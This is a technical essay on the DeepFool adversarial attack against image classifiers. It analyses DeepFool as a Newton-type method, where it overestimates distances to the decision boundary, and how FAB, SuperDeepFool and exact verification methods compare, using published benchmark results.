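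From (1, 3) in the parabola example, the l-infinity version changes both coordinates by 2/3 and lands at (1.667, 2.333), again past the boundary. The smallest l-infinity change that reaches the boundary is 0.562. The step is too long here, but its direction is correct because it depends only on the signs of the gradient's components, which are the same at the input and at the nearest boundary point. The l2 step from the same input points about 10 degrees away from the shortest l2 path.

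The norm can also change which rival class is closest. Suppose two rivals both have scores 1 below the current class's, with margin gradients (3, 4) and (5.5, 0). Under the l2 norm their distances are 0.2 and 0.182, so DeepFool steps toward the second. Under the l-infinity norm the distances are 0.143 and 0.182, so it steps toward the first.

### A form of Newton's method

Newton's method finds a zero of a function of one variable by repeatedly replacing x with x − F(x)/F′(x). With several variables and equally many equations, it solves a linear system at each step, and that system normally has one solution. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier, however, is given by a single equation, F(x) = 0, in 3,072 unknowns. The linearised equation has a hyperplane of solutions, and DeepFool takes the one closest to the current point.

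Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that their two-class algorithm is Newton's method for underdetermined systems, also known as the normal flow method. The name fits because each step is normal, or perpendicular, to the surface on which F keeps its current value. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, credit Ben-Israel with the explicit form, which uses the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. For one equation, the pseudoinverse of the gradient is the gradient divided by its squared length, and multiplying it by −F gives the DeepFool step.

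Fassino and Torrente (2010), in *Simple Varieties for Empirical Points*, state the normal flow algorithm in almost the same form as DeepFool, but their version stops when a step is shorter than a threshold. DeepFool stops when the label changes, because an attacker needs a point across the boundary rather than exactly on it.

The lp versions have counterparts too. Polyak and Tremba minimise the step in an arbitrary norm and note that each norm gives a different method. *Sparse solutions of optimal control via Newton method for under-determined systems* (2019) uses the l1 norm to find solutions with few non-zero entries.

 

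*Directional Newton methods in n variables* (Levin and Ben-Israel, 2001) proves quadratic convergence for a single equation in many variables when the steps run close to the gradient or, as in DeepFool's l1 limit, along its largest component. Quadratic convergence means that each error is roughly proportional to the square of the one before. The second parabola run shows this pattern, with F falling from 0.498 to 0.028 and then to 0.0001.

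Polyak and Tremba also prove that a solution exists within a certain distance. Suppose that, within a distance ρ of the input, the gradient of F is never shorter than μ and changes by at most L per unit of distance. If F at the input is less than μρ, then the boundary is at most F/μ away. For the parabola and the input (1, 3), μ is 1, so the theorem puts the boundary at most 2 away. This bound is correct but loose, since the true distance is 0.702.

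Their guarantee for full Newton steps, the kind DeepFool takes, is narrower because it requires F at the input to be at most 2μ²/L. That bound is 1 for the parabola, but F at (1, 3) is 2. Polyak and Tremba therefore shorten the early steps by a factor of μ²/(LF), which would cut the first step from (1, 3) to a quarter of its length. DeepFool does not shorten its steps this way, and the constants needed to do so would be hard to obtain for a neural network. Polyak and Tremba themselves call μ hard to estimate in most applications.

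None of these results shows that the method finds the nearest solution, and Polyak and Tremba state that they cannot guarantee it. *A gradient-type algorithm for constrained optimization with applications to multi-objective optimization* (2017) raises the question of whether the steps need to be perpendicular, given that the equation has so many solutions. Any solution is enough if the goal is to solve the equation, but a robustness score requires the nearest one.

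Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their algorithm greedy because each step is the shortest one from the current point to the current approximation of the boundary, regardless of how far the point has already moved from the original image. They also describe the two-class version as gradient descent on F with an automatic step size, and compare the multiclass version to sequential convex programming, which solves a series of problems with linearised constraints.

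### The 2015 comparison

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues on six networks, two for each of three image collections. The table gives the average l2 length of the perturbation relative to that of the image, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
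| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | not run |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not run |

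The ImageNet times come from a graphics processor and the others from a 2015 laptop, so only times within a row are comparable.

FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as long as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 25 times as long for GoogLeNet. On the MNIST LeNet, FGSM's perturbations were as long as the images themselves. However, the comparison favoured DeepFool because the experimenters found the smallest ε that made each network misclassify 90 per cent of the images, then used it for all of them. Images that needed only a small change therefore received a much larger one from FGSM, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each image.

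This alone could account for a large difference. Suppose the minimal distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both attacks use the best direction for every image. The average distance is then 0.5, but the single perturbation size that fools the network on 90 per cent of the images is 0.9, which is 1.8 times as long. Images the network already misclassified reduce this effect somewhat, since they count towards the 90 per cent. Finding the smallest sufficient ε for each image would have shown how much DeepFool gains from its directions.

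Using the l2 norm also put FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, which suits the l-infinity norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four smaller networks with the l-infinity version of DeepFool, FGSM's perturbations were only 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's. On the CIFAR-10 LeNet, the relative sizes were 0.028 for FGSM and 0.015 for DeepFool. FGSM still used a single ε for all images, set so that the network misclassified 90 per cent of them.

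The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer because that method also searches separately for each image. Its perturbations were 4 to 30 per cent longer than DeepFool's, and it took at least 30 times as long to find them. Both methods rely on local gradients and could miss the same nearer points, so the small difference in length does not show that either came close to the minimum. Later attacks, including the one that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first presented in *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), found smaller perturbations.

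DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps to change the label. Such short runs are weak evidence that networks are almost linear between an image and the boundary. The run from (1, 3), for example, took a single step because F curved and the step overshot.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the four smaller networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on images perturbed by either DeepFool or FGSM. Training on DeepFool examples raised robustness by about 50 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent for the Network in Network. Training on FGSM examples sometimes lowered robustness, and it raised the Network in Network's test error from 11.5 to 21.2 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent after training on DeepFool examples. They suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large, and doubling or tripling the length of the DeepFool perturbations did make the retrained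 network less robust.

However, they measured these gains with DeepFool itself. Training on DeepFool examples might have made the network harder for DeepFool to attack without moving its boundary away from the images by the same amount. A different minimum-norm attack would have been a better check.

### DeepFool as a measuring tool

Other researchers soon used DeepFool to measure distances rather than to attack networks. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance it found to the boundary during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined for both training and test images, though adversarial training greatly weakened the decline. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. They treat the results as upper bounds on the true distance, so the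 decline shows that the boundary moved closer only if DeepFool's overestimate did not shrink over the same period.

Mickisch and colleagues also mention Jiang and colleagues, who estimate the distance with a single DeepFool step towards a chosen class. This is faster, but one step may not change the label, so the estimate is no longer an upper bound. In the parabola run from (2, 1), the first step has length 0.728, below the true distance of 0.908.

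Researchers still use DeepFool to move images just across the decision boundary. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) tested whether sellers of training data could inflate scores that estimate how strongly a network memorises each example. They thought images close to the boundary might score higher, but DeepFool perturbations hardly changed the scores.

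## Why DeepFool stops at a boundary point that is not the nearest

DeepFool's single step from (1, 3) has length 0.894, although the parabola is 0.702 away. Most of the excess is overshoot, because the step crosses the boundary after 0.713 and keeps going. The remaining 0.01 comes from the step's direction, which is about 10 degrees off the shortest path. With more than two classes, DeepFool can also take a longer path by moving toward a class whose boundary is not the nearest.

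### Overshoot, drift and the wrong rival

A line search removes the overshoot with little computation. It finds where the label changes on the segment between the original image and the final one, for instance by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the segment's length and need no gradients.

DeepFool can also miss the nearest point without overshooting. From (2, 1), on the other side of the parabola, all of its steps stay in the original class. Before the stretch they end 0.917 from the input, while the nearest boundary point is 0.908 away. The steps point in different directions, and their sum is not the shortest path from the original image. Croce and Hein (2020) make this criticism in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They argue that DeepFool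 is designed to reach the boundary quickly, but that nothing in the algorithm favors ending near the original image.

The linearised problem has many solutions, so a method could favour those close to the original image. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) notes that a method of this kind has to pick one solution before it can linearise again. From the second step onwards, DeepFool picks without taking the original image into account.

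DeepFool also chooses the rival class at each step using only local information, and any steps towards a class it later abandons remain in the total perturbation. Suppose the first step moves the image 0.3 towards class B. The gradients then change, class C appears closer, and a second step of 0.4, at right angles to the first, reaches the boundary with C. The total perturbation has length 0.5, but if that boundary is flat, the image started only 0.4 away from it.

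Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, normally chooses its rival class the way DeepFool does. They also tested a version that keeps one target class for a whole run and then tries others. With the ten highest-scoring classes as targets, this version almost always found more adversarial examples than the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, but the standard version was almost always better on MNIST.

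*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) also describes DeepFool and FAB as choosing their targets step by step. Its attack combines an existing version of PGD with a new way of ranking target classes that no longer relies on the network's confidence alone. The paper reports a higher success rate than the previous best attack, at five times the speed. This result suggests that the choice of target matters, but it does not measure how much distance DeepFool loses, because it concerns attacks with a fixed budget.

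### What the convergence proof covers

*Revisiting DeepFool* gives a convergence result for two-class networks. It considers a ball of radius ε around the input that contains at least one boundary point. Inside the ball, the gradient of F changes by at most L per unit of distance and is never shorter than ζ. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\zeta^2}{L^2},$$

then, according to the proposition, DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the decision boundary.

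The condition cannot be right as printed, because it compares a length with a squared length. The bound ζ is measured in score per unit of distance and L in score per unit of distance squared, so ζ/L is a length. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies the left side by 255 and the right side by 65,025, which makes the condition 255 times easier to meet even though the network and the images are the same.

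The appendix proof does not make clear which condition was meant. It uses Lε/ζ² < 1, which differs from the printed condition and has inconsistent units too. The error arises where the proof bounds F by 2Lε, which has the units of a gradient.

The lines before that are sound, and a correct condition follows from them. At the end of a step of length $s_n$, the linear approximation is zero, so F itself is at most $L s_n^2/2$ in size. The next step is F divided by a gradient of length at least ζ, and therefore

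$$s_{n+1} \le \frac{L}{2\zeta}\, s_n^2.$$

The steps shrink to zero if the first one is shorter than 2ζ/L, which agrees with the condition Polyak and Tremba give for full Newton steps. The first step is that short if ε < ζ/L, provided the two bounds on the gradient hold out to a distance of about 3.5ζ/L, which the run cannot exceed. For the parabola, ζ is 1 and L is 2, so the corrected condition covers inputs within 0.5 of the boundary, and the input (1, 3) is farther away than that.

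Even if DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point, that point may not be the nearest. If DeepFool ignored its stopping rule after the step from (1, 3), its next steps would return to the boundary and converge to (1.627, 2.648), even without the convergence guarantee. That point is 0.719 from the input, but the first step crossed the boundary at a distance of 0.713.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition does not show that the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. They add that DeepFool typically stops after fewer than four steps, so its end point may not lie on the boundary. The proposition also requires F to be continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks.

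### Two tests on CIFAR-10

A minimal perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, so shrinking it by any amount should restore the original label. *Revisiting DeepFool* applies this test to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with 94 per cent accuracy. It multiplies each DeepFool perturbation by a factor γ below 1 and records the fooling rate, the share of images whose label the shrunken perturbation still changes. If the perturbations were minimal, the rate would collapse just below γ = 1, but the sharp fall came at about 0.9. Stretching the perturbations by a factor of 1.02 would by itself put the fall at about 0.98, so most of the overshoot came from DeepFool's steps.

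The same researchers added a line search to DeepFool on four other CIFAR-10 networks, one normally trained and three adversarially trained, and the perturbations became 15 to 19 per cent shorter. On the normally trained network, a WRN-28-10, the line search reduced the l2 length from 0.19 to 0.16, but SuperDeepFool with a line search reached 0.09. Overshoot therefore accounted for less than a third of DeepFool's excess length on that network.

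The shrinking test cannot detect a wrong direction because it searches only along the path that DeepFool found. To check the direction, the researchers plotted cosine B for 1,000 images, measured at the boundary after a line search. The values did not cluster around 1, as they would if the perturbations were minimal.

Their table of cosines, also based on 1,000 images, gives DeepFool 0.89 on LeNet, 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, which are angles of 27, 82 and 78 degrees between the perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint. DeepFool's perturbation is the sum of its steps, each taken along the gradient at the current point. On the two deeper networks, the final gradient was therefore almost perpendicular to the sum of the earlier steps, even though there were only a few of them. This is strong evidence that a network need not be nearly linear for DeepFool to finish in a few steps.

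However, the table takes the gradient at x + r, the end of the whole perturbation, while the plot takes it at the boundary. This makes little difference on the parabola, where B for the step from (1, 3) is 0.981 at the end point and 0.986 at the crossing. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps between one linear piece and the next, so an overshoot of a tenth could change it far more. Overshoot may therefore contribute to the low values, along with a slanted path.

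The cosines also can't be converted directly into excess length. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would make DeepFool's path almost five times the minimum length. On the WRN-28-10, DeepFool's perturbations after the line search were less than twice as long as SuperDeepFool's. Unless SuperDeepFool's perturbations were also much longer than the minimum, either the boundary is far from flat or the gradient at the end point differs considerably from the normal at the crossing.

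### How FAB pulls the search back

FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary attack, linearises the margin functions at the current image and picks the closest face, as DeepFool does. It then makes two projections onto that face, one from the current image $x^{(i)}$ and one from the original image $x^{(0)}$. If P(z) is the point on the face closest to z, the next image is a mixture of the two:

$$x^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x^{(i)}) + \alpha\,P(x^{(0)}).$$

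Since both projections lie on the linearised boundary, so does the mixture. With α = 0 this is essentially DeepFool's step, and a larger α pulls the search towards the original image. FAB sets the weight from the distances $d_i$ and $d_0$ of the current and original images to the face:

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{d_i}{d_i + d_0},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

Croce and Hein set the cap $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the current image is close to the boundary, $d_i$ is small and FAB stays near that image, where the linear approximation is most accurate.

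Suppose FAB has reached (1.8, 2.6), the point where DeepFool stops after starting from (1, 3). Projecting from this point gives (1.635, 2.646), which is 0.727 from the input. Projecting from the input gives (1.681, 2.811), which is 0.707 away. A mixture of the two projections with a weight of 0.1 on the second is 0.723 from the input. Each step therefore gains little, and FAB needs many steps.

On the boundary, $d_i$ and α are both zero, so the search would otherwise stay where it first landed. FAB therefore takes a backward step each time the label changes, moving the image a tenth of the way back to the original before linearising again. It keeps the closest misclassified image found so far and refines it after the last iteration with a short line search. This search treats F as linear along the segment between that image and the original, moves to the predicted crossing, and repeats this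 three times. Like DeepFool, FAB also lengthens its steps slightly to cross the boundary sooner, by 5 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

FAB's projections also stay within the limits on pixel values, whereas the DeepFool version that Croce and Hein describe projects first and clips afterwards. For the two-pixel image (0, 1), where clipping left DeepFool short of the boundary, a single FAB projection finds the shortest permitted change.

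Croce and Hein tested these additions separately on an adversarially trained MNIST network, using the l-infinity norm. The pull towards the original image improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. When they included the backward step, capping the pull at 0.1 did better than capping it at zero with the same number of restarts. A cap of zero amounts to a DeepFool that keeps returning to the boundary, so the pull helps by itself, at least on this network.

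### How SuperDeepFool corrects the direction

SuperDeepFool keeps DeepFool's steps and adjusts their sum afterwards:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image until the label changes, and call the end point $\tilde{x}$.
2. Compute the gradient w, at $\tilde{x}$, of the margin function between the original class and the new one.
3. Replace the displacement $r = \tilde{x} - x^{(0)}$ with its component along w:

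$$r' = \frac{r^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

4. If $x^{(0)} + r'$ still has the new label or any other wrong one, stop. Otherwise, continue from there with step 1.

The projection approximates the boundary as a flat surface that passes through $\tilde{x}$ perpendicular to w, and finds the point on this surface closest to the original image. If the boundary is flat and $\tilde{x}$ lies on it, this is the nearest point on that piece of the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify the approximation with earlier findings that boundaries have small mean curvature near the data. Because the label at $\tilde{x}$ determines w, the projection does not correct a wrong choice of rival class.

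The projection multiplies the length of the perturbation by the cosine between r and w, so it can never make the perturbation longer. *Revisiting DeepFool* states in a second proposition that if the projection is repeated without DeepFool steps in between, either the cosine approaches 1 or the perturbation shrinks to zero. In the second case the search returns to the original image, so SuperDeepFool also needs DeepFool's steps to reach the boundary. Neither proposition covers alternating between projections and DeepFool steps.

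For the run from (1, 3), the displacement is (0.8, −0.4) and the gradient at (1.8, 2.6) is (−3.6, 1). Their dot product is −3.28 and the squared length of the gradient is 13.96, so the new displacement is (0.846, −0.235). The resulting point is still on the far side of the parabola, and SuperDeepFool stops. A line search then moves it back to the boundary.

| Procedure from (1, 3) | End point | Distance | Angle to shortest path |
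|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (1.8, 2.6) | 0.894 | 9.9° |
| DeepFool, line search | (1.637, 2.681) | 0.713 | 9.9° |
| DeepFool, projection | (1.846, 2.765) | 0.878 | 1.1° |
| DeepFool, projection, line search | (1.677, 2.812) | 0.7025 | 1.1° |
| Nearest boundary point | (1.673, 2.799) | 0.7024 | 0° |

The projection by itself saves little distance, because the flat surface it projects onto passes through a point that has overshot the boundary. It helps by giving a direction along which the line search finds a shorter perturbation. FAB also projects from the input in the same direction, but gives that projection a weight of at most 0.1 in each step.

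On the CIFAR-10 networks, the projection raised B from 0.89 to 0.92 on LeNet, from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on WRN-28-10. The improved values for the two deeper networks still correspond to angles of 44 and 37 degrees, although the table again uses gradients at x + r. When the experimenters first moved the perturbations back to the boundary, SuperDeepFool's cosines were closer to 1 than DeepFool's. Its fooling rate also fell more sharply as γ decreased. The extra computation was modest, with SuperDeepFool using 25 gradient computations per image on WRN-28-10 compared with 14 for DeepFool.

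More frequent projections did not help. On ResNet-18, one projection after every DeepFool step gave a cosine of 0.63, and three projections after every step gave 0.61. Projecting only after every third step gave 0.70. A projection in the middle of a run uses the gradient at a point that may still be far from the boundary, which would explain why it is less useful than one at the end.

### Where projection cannot help

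From the input (0, 1), DeepFool reaches the boundary at (0, 0), a distance of 1, although the nearest boundary point is 0.866 away. The displacement already meets the boundary at a right angle, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Once the 1.02 stretch is removed, a line search cannot shorten it either, because any shorter step in the same direction restores the original label.

If the input moves slightly to the side, the projection partly works again. From (0.1, 1), DeepFool with a line search reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.938, and adding the projection reduces this to 0.841. The nearest boundary point is 0.784 away. B is 0.96 after the line search, which correctly indicates that the attack missed the nearest point.

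The failure at (0, 1) depends on symmetry, but projection also fails to find the nearest boundary point when the attack reaches one that is closer to the input than its neighbours but farther than another part of the boundary. The displacement is again parallel to the normal, and shifting the input slightly does not change which part of the boundary the attack finds.

FAB's basic run from (0, 1) also stays on the vertical line, because both of its projections point straight down. Random restarts can take it off the line. Each begins at a random point half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example so far. Suppose a restart begins at (0.5, 1). If we leave out the small stretch, one FAB step leads to (0.85, 0.6), across the right arm of the parabola, and a line search back towards the input gives a distance of 0.875. Other starting points may do worse, so restarts make finding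 the nearest point more likely but don't guarantee it. SuperDeepFool and DeepFool each make only one run, starting at the original image.

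## How much DeepFool overestimates the distance

Any attack that changes an image's label, including DeepFool, gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary. If DeepFool finds a perturbation of length 0.26 and another attack changes the same image's label with one of length 0.09, the boundary is at most 0.09 away, and DeepFool's estimate is at least 2.9 times the true distance. When the exact distance is unknown, the fairest comparison is therefore with the smallest perturbation found by any attack, which gives a lower bound on DeepFool's error.

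### Comparisons with stronger attacks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared DeepFool with SuperDeepFool, FAB and four other minimum-norm attacks. C&W, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that falls to zero once the label changes. DDN repeatedly projects the perturbation onto a ball around the image, FMN extends DDN to other norms, and ALMA builds on Lagrange multipliers.

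The table gives median l2 lengths, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The factor is DeepFool's median divided by the smallest median from any attack.

| Network | DeepFool | Best attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (CIFAR-10) | 0.15 (14) | SuperDeepFool, 0.10 (32) | 1.5 |
| WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 (14) | SuperDeepFool, 0.09 (25) | 2.9 |
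| ViT-B-16, a transformer (CIFAR-10) | 0.29 (19) | SuperDeepFool, 0.10 (32) | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.31 (23) | SuperDeepFool, 0.09 (37) | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ImageNet) | 1.36 (34) | SuperDeepFool, 0.80 (49) | 1.7 |
| Network with certified training (MNIST) | 5.31 (43) | ALMA, 1.26 (1,000) | 4.2 |

Certified training, in the last row, lowers a provable bound on the network's worst-case loss.

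These factors are rough. From rounding alone, the factor for the WRN-28-10 could be anywhere between 2.7 and 3.1. In the same paper's line-search experiment, DeepFool's distance on a normally trained WRN-28-10 is 0.19, which gives a factor of only 2.1.

The SuperDeepFool team also had an incentive to show that its own attack was better. However, one of its three members, Moosavi-Dezfooli, was the first author of the DeepFool paper, and the evidence for DeepFool's error does not depend on SuperDeepFool's results. On the WRN-28-10, the other five attacks had medians between 0.10 and 0.13, at most half of DeepFool's. On the normally trained ResNet-50, ALMA, FAB and FMN all reached 0.10.

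On the MNIST network with certified training, DeepFool's measured overestimate depends heavily on which attack it is compared with. FAB's median distance was 3.34 after 10,000 gradient computations, so a comparison with FAB alone would have given DeepFool a factor of 1.6 instead of 4.2. C&W changed the label of fewer than 5 per cent of the images, and DeepFool failed on 6.6 per cent. SuperDeepFool came close to ALMA, with a median of 1.37 after 52 gradient computations. On a normally trained MNIST network, SuperDeepFool and the five other attacks had medians between 1.34 and 1.37. This agreement suggests that they were near the minimum, although all six could have missed the same closer points.

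On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's median l-infinity distances were 0.031 and 0.043, about 1.6 times the 0.019 and 0.027 found by a modified SuperDeepFool. On the first network, SuperDeepFool changed half of the labels with less than 5/255, while DeepFool's median was almost exactly 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10. Someone who ran only DeepFool would therefore conclude that this network withstands that budget on about half of the images.

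### The AttackBench ranking

Cinà and colleagues included DeepFool in AttackBench, which allows every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their software wraps the network, counts the passes and saves the closest adversarial example that appears during the run, even if the attack returns a more distant one. For each image, they then compare each attack's distance with the smallest distance that any attack found. SuperDeepFool was not among the attacks tested. Several members of the team had developed attacks that were tested, including DDN, which ranked first under the l2 norm on CIFAR-10.

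They score each attack by how fast it brings robust accuracy down as the budget grows. Let A be the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, and A* the area under the curve for the smallest known distances. With ρ for the accuracy on unperturbed images and ε₀ for the budget at which the second curve reaches zero, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

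An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100 per cent, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero.

The score can't be converted directly into the factor by which an attack overestimates the distance. Suppose the smallest known distances for five correctly classified images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. An attack that needs exactly twice the distance for every image scores 54 per cent. If the smallest known distance for the hardest image is 2.0 instead of 0.9, an attack that still needs twice the distance for every image scores 82 per cent, because ε₀ rises with the hardest image's distance.

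The table gives the l2 scores of DeepFool, DDN and FGM (the l2 counterpart of FGSM) on five CIFAR-10 networks. All three implementations come from the open-source library Foolbox.

| Network | DeepFool | FGM | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WRN-28-10 | 67.2% | 45.5% | 98.0% |
| Certified training | 57.6% | 45.6% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 35.9% | 96.6% |
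| Adversarial training against unseen attacks | 27.1% | 25.6% | 97.9% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 0.9% | 38.6% | 83.2% |
| Average | 40.6% | 38.2% | 92.9% |

DeepFool's average is among the five worst l2 results. This is partly because one network uses gradient obfuscation, a defence that makes gradients uninformative, but without that network DeepFool still averages only 50 per cent, compared with 95 for DDN. However, DeepFool needs far fewer passes. On the undefended network it used about 160 per image, while DDN used almost the whole budget.

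For the single-step FGM attack, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation size that worked on each image, which the 2015 comparison did not do. DeepFool still beat FGM on four of the five networks under the l2 norm, though only narrowly on one of them.

Under the l-infinity norm, FGSM did better than DeepFool, averaging 62.9 per cent against 46.8. Leaving out the network with gradient obfuscation narrows the gap to about 66 against 58. In 2015, DeepFool had done better than FGSM under this norm too. The per-image search probably explains part of the reversal, but the networks also differ. Four of the five in AttackBench have defences, and none of those in 2015 did.

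Results also depend on the implementation. On the undefended network, the DeepFool version in ART, another library, scored 47.9 per cent instead of 67.2 per cent. It used 20 times as many backward passes and changed the label of only 78 per cent of the images.

### Exact distances for small networks

An exact answer requires a proof that no closer adversarial example exists. Such a proof is possible in principle for ReLU networks because they have finitely many linear pieces. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses Reluplex, a solver for systems of linear equations and ReLU conditions, to check whether any image within a distance δ of the original receives a chosen wrong label. Reluplex either finds such an image, which lowers the upper bound on the minimum distance, or proves that there is none, which raises the lower bound.

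They took the first upper bound from C&W and halved the range until it was narrower than 0.001, which takes six queries from a starting distance of 0.042. Each query can be very slow because the underlying problem is NP-complete, so they used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and only ten images. Each image has nine possible wrong labels, which makes 90 problems per network and norm.

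For the normally trained network under the l-infinity norm, Reluplex solved 38 of the 90 problems before time ran out. On those 38, C&W's average distance was 0.042, and the average true minimum was 0.038. For an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex solved 81 problems, and C&W's average was 0.211 against a true minimum of 0.193. The average gap was 11.6 per cent for both networks. Under the l1 norm, the gap was 6.3 per cent for the adversarially trained network, but Reluplex solved only six problems for the normally trained one.

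Averages over all 90 problems misleadingly show smaller gaps. When a run timed out, Carlini and colleagues recorded the best example found so far, so those averages include distances that nobody has proved minimal. The solved problems were also easier in that C&W found closer adversarial examples for them. For the normally trained network, C&W's average l-infinity distance was 0.042 on the solved problems and 0.063 on all 90.

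Even on this tiny network, the true minimum was often 30 or 40 per cent below C&W's distance, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the known solution, gradient descent found it, but random steps at the start did not help much. This matters for the yardstick on larger networks, because several attacks can find similar distances and still all miss the nearest point.

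*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls the Reluplex method slow and unable to scale to large networks, and credits later work with improving its efficiency. One of the works it cites, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), formulates the search as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The standard way to encode a ReLU with input a and output z uses one variable b that is either 0 or 1. If a is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the conditions are

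$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge a, \quad z \le u\,b, \quad z \le a - l\,(1-b).$$

Setting b to 1 forces z to equal a, and setting it to 0 forces z to be zero. Each combination of these choices selects one linear piece of the network. A solver does not have to try every combination, because it can discard whole groups once it has shown that they contain nothing closer than the best example so far. When no groups remain, the best example found is the closest one. The formulation handles the l1, l2 and l-infinity distances without extra integer variables, whereas Carlini and colleagues did not cover l2.

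A geometric search could also use the linear pieces. Each piece is a polytope, a region with flat faces, and the decision boundary inside it is also flat. The search would find the closest boundary point in each piece, starting with the pieces nearest to the image, and stop once all remaining pieces were farther away than the closest boundary point found so far. DeepFool's step is similar, but it uses only the piece that contains the current point and ignores where that piece ends.

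Carlini and colleagues tested C&W, not DeepFool, so their results are relevant here only because SuperDeepFool, the attack DeepFool is measured against, may also overestimate the distance. If it did so by the same 11.6 per cent on the WRN-28-10, DeepFool's factor there would be 3.2 instead of 2.9. That is a guess, since Carlini and colleagues used a different network, norm and attack.

### When the error changes a conclusion

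If DeepFool overestimated every distance by the same factor, one could still use it to compare networks. The factors in the first table range from 1.5 to 4.2, however. Suppose two networks have true distances $d_1 < d_2$ and DeepFool overestimates them by factors $c_1$ and $c_2$. DeepFool puts the networks in the wrong order whenever

$$\frac{c_1}{c_2} > \frac{d_2}{d_1}.$$

This appears to have happened with two of the three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks (R1, R2 and R3) on which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested a line search. The table gives the l2 lengths of the perturbations. Every attack except the one in the first row ends with a line search.

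| Attack | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, no line search | 1.02 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| DeepFool | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| ALMA | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| DDN | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| FAB | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| FMN | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

DeepFool ranks R2 as the most robust of the three networks, 27 per cent ahead of R3, but all five other attacks put R3 ahead of R2. Judged by the smallest lengths in the table, R3 leads R2 by 14 per cent. DeepFool without a line search reverses this order because it overestimates the distance by a factor of 1.9 on R2 and 1.3 on R3. A line search shortens its perturbations on both networks but does not correct the order. FMN has the same problem, since it ranks R1 first although four other attacks find much shorter perturbations for that network.

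In another experiment, DeepFool ranked two networks correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference between them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Adding the layer raised DeepFool's median distance from 0.40 to 0.90, or 125 per cent. SuperDeepFool's median rose from 0.16 to 0.21 (31 per cent), and ALMA's from 0.19 to 0.23 (21 per cent). On MobileNet, a smaller architecture, the increase was 86 per cent with DeepFool and 15 per cent with SuperDeepFool. Max-pooling does seem to make these networks more robust, but most of the increase that DeepFool measured came from its own error.

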